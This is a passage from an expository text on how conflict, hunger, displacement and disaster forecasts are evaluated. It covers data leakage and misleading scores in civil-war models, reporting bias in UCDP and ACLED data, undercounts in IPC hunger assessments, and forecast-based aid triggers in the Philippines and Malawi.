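| Country | Used for | Did war begin? | Farm exports | Filled before splitting | Filled after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | training | yes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | training | yes | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C | training | no | 20 | 20 | 20 |
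| D | training | no | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| E | test | yes | missing | 35 | 25 |
| F | test | no | missing | 15 | 25 |

A model trained on countries A to D would learn that war begins where farm exports are above 25%. If the researcher fills in the missing values before splitting the data, country E gets 35%, the average for countries where war began, and F gets 15%, the average for countries at peace. The model then classifies both correctly and gets a perfect score, although the real farm export figures for both countries are unknown. It would do so even if the link between farm exports and war in A to D were pure chance.

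If the researcher splits the data first, the filling program can't use the test countries' outcomes. It gives both countries the training average of 25, so the model cannot tell them apart. A real forecaster doesn't know next year's outcome either.

Muchlinski's team filled the gaps using a random forest instead of simple averages, but the effect was similar. When Kapoor and Narayanan plotted the filled values for farm exports, they bunched in separate ranges for war and peace, whereas the real values overlapped a good deal. This helped random forests more than logistic regression, because the trees in a random forest can predict peace for values within a narrow range, while logistic regression can only make the risk rise or fall steadily as exports increase.

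The table shows the AUCs that each paper published for its best model, and those that Kapoor and Narayanan got after removing the leak.

| Paper | Best complex model, published | Best complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The first row (from the test on years after 2000) is weak evidence of how good random forests are, because hardly any real data remained to test them on. Kapoor and Narayanan also had to use a different program to fill in missing values, since the original one can't handle a column with no values, and they do not recommend testing on such data. The other two papers allow a fairer comparison because only about 17% of their values were missing. In both, the advantage of the complex models disappeared or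 nearly did. Wang's test also mixed later years into the training data. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained only on years before 1988, Wang's best model scored 0.77 and the best logistic regression scored 0.80.

They found a cruder leak in a 2019 paper by Kaufman and others, which tried to predict whether a country would be at war in a given year. The predictors included counts from other datasets of the civil wars under way in the country that year. Without such variables, the best model's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 97.4%. Predicting that each country would remain at war or at peace, as it had been the year before, was right 97.5% of the time. The original paper had compared its models only with always predicting peace, which was right 86.1% of the time.

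Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on civil war prediction and found leakage in four, the same four that had claimed complex models beat logistic regression. So leakage probably accounts for most of the claimed advantage. The problem extends beyond political science. Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews from 17 fields, which together had found errors in 329 papers that used machine learning.

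### A ranking based on eleven wars

A test can also mislead because of how researchers calculate the score. In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) built a model from theories of how political conflict escalates and reported that it beat models that used data without such a theory. The basic versions of their model had AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85, and other versions reached up to 0.92.

Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, found that this ranking depended on Blair and Sambanis's unusual decision to smooth the ROC curves. With few wars in the test data, a ROC curve looks like a staircase, because recall jumps each time the model picks out another war. Most researchers measure the area under the staircase. Blair and Sambanis instead measured the area under a smooth curve, a method that assumes the forecasts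 for war and for peace each follow a bell curve.

When Beger and colleagues used the unsmoothed curves and corrected some other errors, several of the rival models performed better than the theory-based one. Blair and Sambanis had set up two of the rival models incorrectly. They had also scored their forecasts for the first half of 2016 by whether a country was at war, although they had forecast whether a war would begin.

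Blair and Sambanis (2021) replied in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?* that their model did not do worse. They called the criticisms "misguided or inconsequential" and said their critics' conclusions depended on a minor technical question, whether to smooth the curves. Both sides therefore agree that the ranking depends largely on smoothing.

The test data contained only 11 onsets, so each one has a large effect on a model's AUC. The AUC is the average, over the 11 onsets, of the share of peaceful cases that the model ranked below that onset. If a model ranked one onset last instead of first, its AUC would fall by 1/11, or about 0.09.

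Kapoor and Narayanan estimated this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test data and recalculating the scores. For forecasts one month ahead, the 95% interval for the theory-based model's AUC ran from 0.66 to 0.95. The four rivals' intervals were almost the same, starting between 0.62 and 0.65 and ending between 0.93 and 0.95. Even with the smoothed curves that Blair and Sambanis prefer, the theory-based model was not significantly better than any of its rivals. Eleven wars are too few to show which model is best, so neither side's ranking deserves much confidence.

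### A score that rewards "no change"

One of the scores in the first VIEWS competition favoured forecasts of no change. Entrants had to predict the change in the number of deaths on a logarithmic scale:

$$y=\log(X_{\text{later}}+1)-\log(X_{\text{now}}+1)$$

Here $X$ is the number of deaths in a month. If it stays the same, $y$ is zero, and if the violence escalates, $y$ is positive. The organisers had announced that they would use squared error. They also introduced a new score called TADDA (targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation), which was meant to penalise forecasts that got the direction of change wrong. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, set out the formula:

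$$\text{TADDA}=|\hat{y}-y|+a$$

The penalty $a$ applies only if the forecast $\hat{y}$ and the outcome $y$ lie on opposite sides of a band from −0.048 to 0.048, or about a 5% change either way. When it applies, it equals the distance from the forecast to the nearer edge of the band. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a country had 99 deaths this month, and the month being forecast has a 60% chance of about 164 deaths and a 40% chance of about 73. On the logarithmic scale, these are changes of +0.5 and −0.3, and their probability-weighted average is 0.18.

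| Forecast | TADDA if deaths rise | TADDA if deaths fall | Expected TADDA | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (the average) | 0.32 | 0.48 + 0.132 = 0.612 | 0.437 | 0.154 |
| 0 (no change) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.420 | 0.186 |

The average is the better forecast by squared error, but "no change" is better by TADDA because it never incurs the penalty. Without the penalty, the average would also score better under TADDA, at 0.384 against 0.420 for "no change". The best forecast under TADDA is 0.048, at the edge of the band, with an expected score of 0.410. A forecaster who thinks escalation is more likely than not therefore gets the best score by predicting almost no escalation.

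No entry in the competition beat the no-change forecast on TADDA. To find out why, Bracher and colleagues built a very simple model that treated a country's last nine monthly death counts as equally likely outcomes. They used it to make one set of forecasts suited to squared error and another suited to TADDA. The table compares the average scores of both sets with those of the VIEWS team's own combined forecast, for African countries in 2017–2019, two to seven months ahead.

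| Forecast | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| VIEWS combined forecast | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Simple model, suited to squared error | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Simple model, suited to TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

VIEWS had the best squared error, 30% lower than the "no change" forecast's, but the worst TADDA. Most entrants designed their models to minimise squared error, as the organisers had asked, so the models' poor TADDA scores are weak evidence that they couldn't predict changes in violence. The simple model shows that a forecast can beat "no change" on TADDA if its developer aims for that score.

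### The forecaster's dilemma

People often evaluate forecasts only after a disaster. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter. Prosecutors had put them on trial for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2015, Italy's supreme court upheld the scientists' acquittal and the official's reduced sentence. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate that if people judge forecasts only on the disasters that occurred, the best strategy is to always predict disaster.

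Suppose there are storms on 50 of 1,000 days. One forecaster warns of a storm on 50 days and is right on 35 of them. Another warns of a storm every day. A test that includes only the days with storms measures recall, the share of storms that were predicted. It favors the second forecaster, who predicted all of them, over the first, who predicted 70%. A test that includes only the days with warnings measures precision, the share of warnings that were right. It favors the first forecaster, at 70%, over the second, at 5%.

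The same thing happens with forecasts of a quantity, such as temperature. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and a part that nobody could. The best possible forecast was the knowable part. An "extremist" forecast added 2.5 to it every time. (The outcomes had a standard deviation of 1, so this is a huge error.)

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
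|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist did better on the highest outcomes because in most of those cases the unpredictable part of the outcome happened to be large. Even the best possible forecast is too low on such days. The problem is therefore worst where outcomes are hardest to predict.

A second test can select the cases in which each forecaster predicted a high value, whatever happened afterwards. In those cases the unknowable part averages zero, so the best possible forecast is right on average, while the extremist's is still 2.5 too high. The simulation's set-up implies an expected squared error of 0.67 for the best possible forecast and 6.92 for the extremist's.

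Zhang and colleagues tested AI weather models by measuring errors on days when a record was broken, which favours any model that tends to forecast too much heat. Their comparison of precision and recall is better evidence for the physics-based model because precision also accounts for false alarms. For forecasts that give probabilities, Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that count every day but give extra weight to extreme values. Van Velthoven and colleagues later used such scores for AI ensembles.

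The dilemma can also change what forecasters say. According to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), forecasters who know they will be judged only when extreme events occur have an incentive to exaggerate the probability of such events. They get credit for an exaggerated warning if the event occurs, and nobody checks the warning if it doesn't.

### An aftershock model and two numbers

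In 2018, DeVries and others published a neural network in *Nature* that forecast where aftershocks would occur after a large earthquake. They used a worldwide catalogue, whereas an earlier attempt had covered the aftershocks of only one earthquake, according to *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019). They divided the area around each earthquake into cells, and the network estimated the probability of at least one aftershock in each cell from 12 measures of how the earthquake had changed the stress in the rock. The network had 13,451 adjustable parameters and an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb stress, a classic measure.

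Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, got the same AUC of 0.85 from a logistic regression with two adjustable numbers. Its only input was the sum of the sizes of the stress changes. They then left out stress, which scientists have to estimate using uncertain assumptions, and used the distance $r$ from the fault rupture and the average distance $d$ that the fault had slipped, both in metres:

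$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(10.18-2.32\log_{10}r+1.16\log_{10}d)}}$$

For a fault that slipped one metre, this gives 71% for a cell 10 kilometres away and 19% for a cell 100 kilometres away. The AUC was 0.86, slightly higher than the network's.

The network's developers had compared it with a weak baseline, as happened with the neural networks on ClimateBench. They had a better one available, because largely the same team had reported in 2017 that several simple measures of stress had AUCs of about 0.85. No data leak explained the network's score.

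Despite an AUC of 0.85, most of the warnings were false alarms, as they are for outbreaks of war, because both events are rare in any one place. At a cut-off of 50%, only 5.4% of the cells that the network marked had an aftershock, and the simple models did no better. The percentages from the formula are therefore useful for ranking cells but far too high to use as actual probabilities.

### Who could have caught the errors

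The errors in the code were the hardest to find. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg discovered the randomly drawn probabilities only by reading the code and the paper side by side. The journal's staff had rerun the 2016 analysis without noticing a problem, as the journal's editor admits in *Adventures in Replication* (Gill, 2018). Rerunning code shows whether it produces the reported numbers, but someone still has to check that it does what the paper describes. The outside critics also missed the leak, which remained in the corrected code until Kapoor and Narayanan found it. They were able to find it because the code and data were public. Three of the 15 papers that met their other criteria had not shared their code and data in full.

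Muchlinski's team had the test data and could have found the leak themselves by counting the missing values. It was harder for Wang and for Colaresi and Mahmood, who received a dataset with the gaps already filled. But they could have compared it with the original, where 777 rows had no value for whether a war had begun, and seen that all 777 were marked "peace" in the filled version.

The researchers could have found other errors without outside help. Kaufman and others could have tried predicting that the previous year's outcome would repeat, and the aftershock team could have compared the network with their own earlier results. Blair and Sambanis could have calculated how uncertain their scores were, although few researchers in the field did so at the time. Kapoor and Narayanan found no uncertainty estimate or significance test in nine of the 12 papers they checked.

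The organisers of the VIEWS competition included a no-change forecast among the models they scored, which let the scoring committee see that the TADDA measure favoured it. The committee judged the entries mainly by squared error instead.

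## What happens when the data are wrong or missing?

Outside researchers caught the errors in the civil war studies by rerunning the tests. Rerunning a test does not reveal errors in the records, because a model's training data and test data usually come from the same records.

Suppose two districts each have violence in half of all months. The violence is reported in 90% of violent months in the district with mobile phone coverage, but in only 40% in the district without it. The records show violence in 45% of months in the covered district and 20% in the other, and a model trained on them will forecast those percentages. The table compares the model with a forecaster who knows the true risk, using the Brier score (lower is better).

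| Forecast for the two districts | Score against the records | Score against what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 20% (the model) | 0.204 | 0.296 |
| 50% and 50% (the true risk) | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Suppose two districts are equally violent, but only one has phones, so more of its attacks are recorded. Because forecasts are tested against these records, a forecast that wrongly predicts more violence in the district with phones scores better than one that correctly predicts equal violence. An agency that followed the higher-scoring forecast would send most of its help to the district with phones.

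### What Uppsala and ACLED count

Many conflict models learn from one of two datasets. Gavrilă (2025), in *Machine learning for humanitarian forecasting*, reviewed 32 works on conflict forecasting and found that 13 used data from ACLED and 10 used data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP).

Uppsala's *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as an organised actor using armed force and directly killing at least one person, at a specific place and date. The event enters the yearly dataset only if the same two opponents, or the same group attacking civilians, cause at least 25 deaths in some calendar year. Once they do, Uppsala also includes their events from years with fewer deaths.

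This rule could mislead a model. The finished records include small clashes that came before a larger conflict but omit those that ended without one, so small clashes look like a more reliable sign of escalation than they are.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) gives a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths for each event. According to UCDP, the true number is quite likely to be higher than the best estimate and very unlikely to be lower. The VIEWS competition used the best estimate as its target, so even a forecast with a perfect score would probably predict too few deaths.

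ACLED sets no minimum number of deaths for including an event (ACLED, *FAQs*, 2020), and it also records riots and peaceful protests. Its data on a country can therefore differ greatly from Uppsala's. For Mexico in 2021, ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and Uppsala recorded 28. Unnamed gangs working for drug cartels did much of the killing, and Uppsala may leave out an event if it is unclear who was responsible.

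ACLED researchers have argued that narrow definitions like Uppsala's distort the picture of political violence. Uppsala's director, Öberg (2025), replied in *Measurement Sophistry* that Uppsala never set out to measure all political violence, and that someone studying civil war is better off without the other kinds. He adds that a wider definition is harder to apply well, because news media miss far more non-lethal events than lethal ones. Croicu and Eck compared the troop movements that peacekeepers recorded in Darfur with those in ACLED's data and found no overlap.

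Öberg's defence seems right, since a dataset can be accurate by its own definitions. But a model trained on Uppsala's data would rate Mexican civilians as fairly safe, and its test scores would not reveal the problem.

### Phones and the news

Both datasets rely heavily on news reports, and researchers seldom have a fuller record to compare them with. The war in Afghanistan was an exception because a military dataset contained almost all insurgent attacks. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2015) checked which of these attacks had appeared in the international news. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to have been reported. Phone coverage seemed to increase violence in the news-based data but had no effect in the military data.

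Weidmann also proposed a check that needs no military records. A huge attack will make the news with or without phones, so if reporting explains the link between phones and violence, the link should weaken as attacks get deadlier. He found this pattern when he applied the check to an earlier study of Africa by Pierskalla and Hollenbach. They disagreed, finding that the effect was stable across levels of severity and held even if a quarter of the events in areas without phone coverage were missing, according to *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026). So it is unclear how much of the African result comes from reporting. The Afghan result is firmer because Weidmann had military records of attacks that the news had missed.

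The news was more reliable about the attacks it did cover. When Weidmann matched Uppsala's records of events in Afghanistan with military reports, the death tolls were fairly accurate. Locations were accurate to the district but often not to the village, especially in remote or dangerous areas. The grid cells used in conflict forecasting are large enough that most of these errors still leave an attack in the right cell, so the attacks that never reached the news are a bigger problem.

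### The last few weeks always look quiet

Other events reach the records late. Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's African data every Sunday for most of a year and noted when each event first appeared. For the week of 17 June 2024, the data contained 445 events on 30 June and 870 by late December. More than half of events appeared within two weeks, but about 16% were still missing after 20 weeks, partly because ACLED sometimes adds many old events at once.

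CAST relies on the latest four weeks of ACLED data. Unless its developers correct for late reports, steady violence will seem to be falling. A test on past data can easily miss this if it uses today's version of the records, which already includes the late events and so gives the model information it would not have had at the time. To run a fair test, the developers would need copies of the old versions. The time stamps in the data are no substitute, because ACLED changes them whenever it edits a record.

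Epidemiologists had the same problem with COVID-19 cases and used a method called nowcasting, which estimates the final count from the incomplete one. If a week's count is usually 51% complete at a certain point and 445 events have been recorded by then, the estimated final total is about 870. A single percentage would not work for all of Africa, because deadlier events appeared sooner and events in countries with repressive governments and restricted media tended to appear later. An uncorrected model would be most likely to underestimate recent violence in those countries.

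### Can a forecast allow for bad data?

One response is to forecast a range of outcomes. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* attributes uncertainty in conflict forecasting to the nature of conflict and the limits of the data. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from real randomness and epistemic if better data or a better model could reduce it. The two are hard to separate in practice. An outbreak of fighting may look random only because nobody has data on what the commanders wanted.

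The researchers estimate the chance of any deaths separately from the likely range of the death toll, partly because missing an event is a different kind of error from getting its death toll wrong. They also tried training separate models for different regions, so that developers could later add data that exist for only one region. The regional models alone did slightly worse than a single model for the whole area, and combining the two did about as well as the single model.

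A range of this kind covers uncertainty about the deaths that Uppsala will record, but not about deaths that nobody reports, because the model is trained to predict only recorded deaths. The same records supply the model's most important inputs, so a district whose violence went unreported last year looks peaceful in the data, and the model forecasts peace there.

Researchers' choice of places to study adds a different bias. English-language research on climate and conflict from 1990 to 2017 concentrated on countries that already had heavy fighting. Countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths were mentioned almost three times as often as the rest. Former British colonies were also mentioned more often, probably because they have better weather records. Of 20 countries at the top of two climate-risk rankings, 11 were not mentioned at all, including Haiti, Honduras and the Philippines.

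Critics concluded that this research overstates the link between climate and conflict. Levy (2018), in *Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate-conflict claims*, accepts that the choice of countries is biased but argues that a more representative choice might reveal a stronger link. He is right that the bias alone doesn't show whether the research overstates or understates the link. A forecaster deciding whether to include drought in a model for Honduras has very little research to go on.

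### How analysts measure hunger

Hunger data rely more on human judgement. The main international standard is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which a group of aid organisations and UN agencies set up in 2004. It puts each district into one of five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency, and catastrophe or famine. A district reaches phase 3 (crisis) when at least 20% of its people are in phase 3 or worse, which is meant to signal that they need urgent help. Donors and agencies use the results to allocate about $6 billion of aid a year.

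In each country, a working group from the UN, charities and national institutions meets two to four times a year. It looks at household surveys, which measure things like how varied people's diets are and whether they skip meals. These indicators often point to different phases for the same place. The group also considers food prices, fighting and natural disasters, then agrees in private on a phase and on the number of people in each phase.

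The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) systematically undercounts hungry people, according to an outside evaluation it requested. Donors and aid workers widely suspect the groups that make its assessments of exaggerating to attract money. The evaluation, *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz, Baylis and colleagues, 2025), examined nearly 10,000 district assessments from 2017 to 2023. The number that put 15% to just under 20% of people in crisis was 46% higher than a smooth distribution would predict, and fewer than expected were just above 20%, the threshold for classifying a district as in crisis.

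The researchers also had the survey indicators for 1,849 of the assessments. In those, the working groups counted 226.9 million people in phase 3 or worse, but a simple average of the indicators gave 293.1 million. On that measure, the groups missed more than one in five hungry people. The researchers roughly calculated that only about 6.5% of the shortfall came from districts near the threshold, so most of it reflects general caution.

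An average of the indicators may also be wrong. Eating wild foods is normal in some places and a sign of desperation in others, and local analysts may know which. The researchers still found an undercount when they left out each indicator in turn, so a single misleading indicator probably doesn't explain it. The groups may also have allowed for food aid that was on its way, but the data were too limited to tell. They undercounted more when the indicators disagreed, which suggests that they were being cautious. In UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, Baylis suggests that the groups choose a lower number when in doubt because they fear being accused of exaggeration.

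### Forecasts of hunger

Analysts at the US government's Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) project the same five phases several months ahead. *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) estimated that the projections were 84% accurate for 25 African countries between 2009 and 2020. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) estimated 78% accuracy over a wider area, with large differences between regions.

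These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often districts stay in the same phase. Changes of phase are harder to forecast. *How accurate is food security early warning?* (Choularton and Krishnamurthy, 2019) found mixed accuracy when districts in Ethiopia were moving into a food crisis. A later study of the Horn of Africa, summarised in *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network*, traced most of the error to climate disasters and fighting that the analysts had not foreseen. Better weather and conflict forecasts could therefore help a good deal, although conflict models are worst at forecasting outbreaks of fighting.

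The 2024 evaluation compared the projections with later phase assessments, which are also expert judgements. If analysts are too cautious both times, the projection counts as correct.

A machine-learning model trained on these phases will reproduce the working groups' caution. Suppose the survey indicators put 23% of a district's people in crisis, but the working group settles on 18%, so the district is recorded as phase 2. A model trained on many such districts will forecast phase 2 for the next one, and that forecast will be scored as correct. Raising every forecast by the average shortfall would not fix this, because the groups undercount most where the evidence conflicts.

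Westerveld and others trained a model of this kind to forecast changes of phase in Ethiopia up to a year ahead. It was at least twice as good as simple baselines at forecasting that a district would get worse, but a district counted as worse when analysts raised its phase. The World Food Programme's HungerMap uses surveys instead of the working groups. Where there are no recent surveys, its models estimate the share of people who eat too little. This works only if those places resemble the ones with surveys, and they may not if war is keeping interviewers out.

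Aid also distorts the records. Hope Michelson, one of Lentz's co-authors, says of hunger assessments that "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong", because a good warning brings food that prevents the crisis. Emanuel (2025) reports in *U.S. famine warning system comes back, but questions loom* that FEWS NET helped warn of a severe drought in Ethiopia in 2016, food aid arrived in time and nobody starved. A model trained on data from that year would learn that a severe drought can pass without famine.

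Fahmy (2026) reports in *UN Warns Hunger Will Deepen in the Middle East* that food and nutrition aid to Sudan, Yemen, South Sudan, Somalia and Nigeria fell by about 62% between 2022 and 2025, and that Yemen's fell by 79%. Models trained on data from the better-funded years will probably underestimate how much hunger a drought or a war now causes, unless aid is one of their inputs.

### Forecasts of displacement

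How accurate a displacement forecast looks depends heavily on what it predicts. The Danish Refugee Council's Foresight model, built with IBM, forecasts the total number of people displaced from a country one to three years ahead. Totals change slowly because most people who have fled stay away for years. If a million people are already displaced and another 50,000 flee, a forecast of "no change" is less than 5% off, but it misses all 50,000 newly displaced people. A small percentage error in the total is therefore weak evidence that a model can warn of new displacement.

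Jetson, an experiment that the UN refugee agency UNHCR began in Somalia in 2017, had the harder task of predicting how many displaced people would arrive in each region the next month. One input was the price of goats. Families sell their goats before a long journey that the animals would not survive, and the extra supply pushes prices down. Jetson was trained on aid workers' counts of arrivals, so it had the same weakness as the conflict models in places where nobody was counting.

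### Losing the data

FEWS NET had run continuously for 40 years when the US government froze foreign aid in January 2025. The contractor that manages it received a stop-work order on 27 January, and the website went offline two days later, according to Context's *Global hunger monitor faces 'large gap' after US aid cuts*. FEWS NET lost its staff worldwide, though many kept working informally, and began rehiring them that summer.

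FEWS NET, the US famine alert system, has only partly recovered from its shutdown. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) found that it had published nothing on Gaza since autumn 2025 and had left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of its August 2026 outlook. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former US aid official, accused the administration of hiding the effects of its own aid cuts. The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities, and promised to resume reporting on the three countries in September.

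By late November, FEWS NET was running out of money again. It cancelled its December update, and more than half of its field workers were due to lose their jobs by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US famine monitor to halt reporting as funding shortfall hits staff* (2026). The State Department said that it did not intend to close FEWS NET and that funding ran until April 2027.

The IPC also has gaps, and other monitoring is shrinking. Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* reports that 18 of the 65 countries and territories chosen for an analysis of food crises in 2025 had no usable data on acute hunger, the lowest coverage in a decade. About 44 million of the estimated 335 million people in crisis-affected areas lived in countries without usable data. A worldwide total that leaves them out can fall even if hunger is rising.

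Conflict and weather models have also lost some of their inputs. In early 2025 the US government stopped funding the Demographic and Health Surveys, a main source of infant mortality figures in poor countries. VIEWS and CAST use infant mortality, but it changes slowly, so their forecasts will probably not get much worse for a few years. The US National Weather Service, short of staff, launched fewer weather balloons in 2025, and AI weather models depend on those observations as much as physics-based ones do.

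A model can keep producing forecasts after its data stop arriving, for example if its developers carry the last known values forward. In Yemen, the IPC's last nationwide projection ran only until February 2026. Heavy fighting resumed in July and has since displaced more than 300,000 people, but Fahmy reports that there is no recent assessment of the areas held by the Houthi rebels. A hunger forecast for those areas would have to start from data collected before the fighting resumed, and nobody could measure its error without a new assessment.

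## What happens when a forecast releases money or alerts automatically?

A hunger forecast based on outdated data does more harm if it releases aid automatically than if an analyst can read it and question it. With automatic release, an error in the model can affect the people the scheme was meant to help without anyone noticing the error.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose an agency can spend 1 million dollars preparing a district for a flood, and this would avoid 4 million dollars of losses if the flood came. If the probability of a flood is $p$, acting avoids $4p$ million dollars of losses on average, but the agency pays its 1 million either way. With $C$ for the cost of acting and $L$ for the loss avoided, acting is worthwhile on average if

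$$pL>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Here the threshold is 1/4, or 25%. Forecasters call this the cost–loss rule, and Mueller and Rauh's condition for intervening in a conflict is a version of it. $L$ includes only the losses that acting would avoid. If the flood would cause 50 million dollars of damage but preparation could prevent only 4 million, the threshold is still 25%.

When the chance of a flood is exactly 25%, the agency breaks even. In 100 such cases it would spend 100 million dollars and avoid 100 million dollars of losses in the 25 floods. The other 75 actions would turn out to be unnecessary. Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, argue that "false alarm" is an unhelpful name for these unnecessary actions, because any scheme that acts on uncertain forecasts will have them. Several of the 28 practitioners they surveyed and the six they interviewed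 mentioned triggers that had released aid wrongly or failed to release it, and said this was hard to explain.

Some aid is useful even if no disaster comes, which lowers the threshold for acting. If 0.6 million dollars of the agency's spending would benefit people anyway (as cash for poor families might), acting is worthwhile when the probability of disaster is above (1 − 0.6)/(4 − 0.6), or about 12%. *Anticipatory action* (2022), by OCHA staff, recommends choosing such measures to reduce the cost of errors.

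Waiting makes a forecast more certain but leaves less time to act. If spending $1 million five days before a flood would avoid $4 million of losses, the spending is worthwhile on average when the chance of a flood is above 25%. If spending the same amount two days before would avoid only $1.5 million, that threshold rises to 67%.

The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. If floods follow only 10% of the forecasts that give a 30% chance of flooding, an agency that acts on 100 of them will spend $100 million to avoid $40 million in losses.

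### A typhoon trigger in the Philippines

For 2021–22 the UN's emergency fund set aside $7.5 million for two Philippine regions that typhoons often hit. OCHA's *Philippines* describes a plan with two stages. Preparations would begin four to seven days before landfall if a storm heading for either region could reach winds above 200 kilometres an hour. The fund would release the money if, at least three days before landfall, the forecast gave a 50% probability that the storm would destroy 80,000 houses.

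That probability came from a damage model built by 510, a data initiative of the Netherlands Red Cross. The model takes the possible tracks and wind speeds in ECMWF's ensemble and estimates how many houses the storm would destroy. The first version of this machine-learning model could make estimates only for whole municipalities because damage records were no more detailed, according to PreventionWeb's *Impact-based forecasting for anticipatory action to typhoons in the Philippines*.

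For less destructive storms, the plan required more certainty, up to a 95% probability of at least 5,000 destroyed houses. The cost–loss rule also gives a lower threshold for worse disasters, but the plan's thresholds differ less than the rule would suggest. If the loss avoided rose in proportion to the damage, a threshold of 95% for 5,000 houses would imply one of about 6% for 80,000. The plan's 50% threshold makes sense if a fixed $7.5 million can prevent only a limited amount of harm, or if the agencies particularly wanted to avoid acting in vain.

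The trigger depends heavily on the forecast of the storm's strength. Some AI ensembles predict tracks well but underestimate the strongest winds, which could cause the trigger to miss more disasters. Storms that strengthen late are a problem for any model. Philippine forecasters told the South China Morning Post that Typhoon Rai in 2021 had exceeded all their predictions. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Peer review of 510's typhoon model and its use in the Philippines* summarises an outside review, which found that the model had a clear use but advised OCHA to address disasters missed because of rapid strengthening.

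OCHA has since added a fallback in its *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025). Each of three regions has its own damage thresholds, which OCHA expects a storm to reach about once in 3.4 years. If the forecast has not reached them three days before landfall but the national weather bureau then reports a super typhoon, the agencies meet to decide whether to release the money.

### Malawi's drought and the wrong maize

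Basis risk is insurers' term for the possibility that the index used to decide a payout won't match people's actual losses. Thompson and Gibbins distinguish two causes. One is chance, since even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 75% will be followed by no disaster a quarter of the time. A fund can plan for this because it averages out over many events, but that doesn't help a family that gets no aid. The other cause is an error in the model, as happened in Malawi.

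In 2015 Malawi's government bought drought insurance for the coming season from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency with its own insurance company. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, describes the terms. Malawi paid a $4.7 million premium. The insurance would pay out if the insurer's model, Africa RiskView, estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people and that helping them would cost more than $58.58 million. Reeves calculates that the payout would be about 27% of the cost above that level, up to $30 million.

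Africa RiskView starts with satellite rainfall estimates. It counts maize as growing after the first ten-day period with 20 millimetres of rain, then calculates the share of the crop's water needs met before harvest. If a district's crop did worse than in recent seasons, the model uses fixed data on how vulnerable the population is to estimate the number of people affected and the cost of helping them.

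Malawi's president declared a state of emergency over the drought in April 2016. In May a national committee working with UN agencies estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid, and it later raised the figure to 6.7 million, more than a third of the population. Africa RiskView's estimate was 20,594 people, all in two central districts, although the south was worst affected. The estimate was far below the threshold, so Malawi got no payout.

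The government objected. African Risk Capacity first checked the rainfall data, which agreed with Malawi's rain gauges. It then surveyed farming households with researchers from a university in Lilongwe and found that many farmers had switched to a type of maize that matures in 90 days. The model had assumed a type that takes 120 to 140 days. African Risk Capacity (2016) explained the error when it announced a payout. According to Reeves, the faster type made up about 60% of the maize planted.

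Suppose 250 millimetres of rain fall in the first 90 days after sowing and another 200 in the next 40. A 130-day crop that needs 450 millimetres gets enough, but a 90-day crop that needs 350 gets only 250, because it has stopped growing before the later rain falls. If farmers planted the 90-day crop and the model assumes the 130-day one, the model will indicate a good season even though the harvest fails.

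With the 90-day maize, the model estimated that the drought had affected about 2 million people. African Risk Capacity amended the policy and announced a payout of $8.1 million on 14 November 2016. Malawi received the money in January 2017. It had planned to receive any payout in May 2016 and start distributing food by August.

The corrected estimate was still less than a third of the committee's. Part of the gap was deliberate, since the policy covered only the effects of that season's drought, while the committee counted everyone short of food, including people who had not recovered from the previous year's floods and drought. The model also left out the rise in food prices. It defined a normal season in each district as the median of the previous five, most of which had been dry, so only two districts counted as unusually dry.

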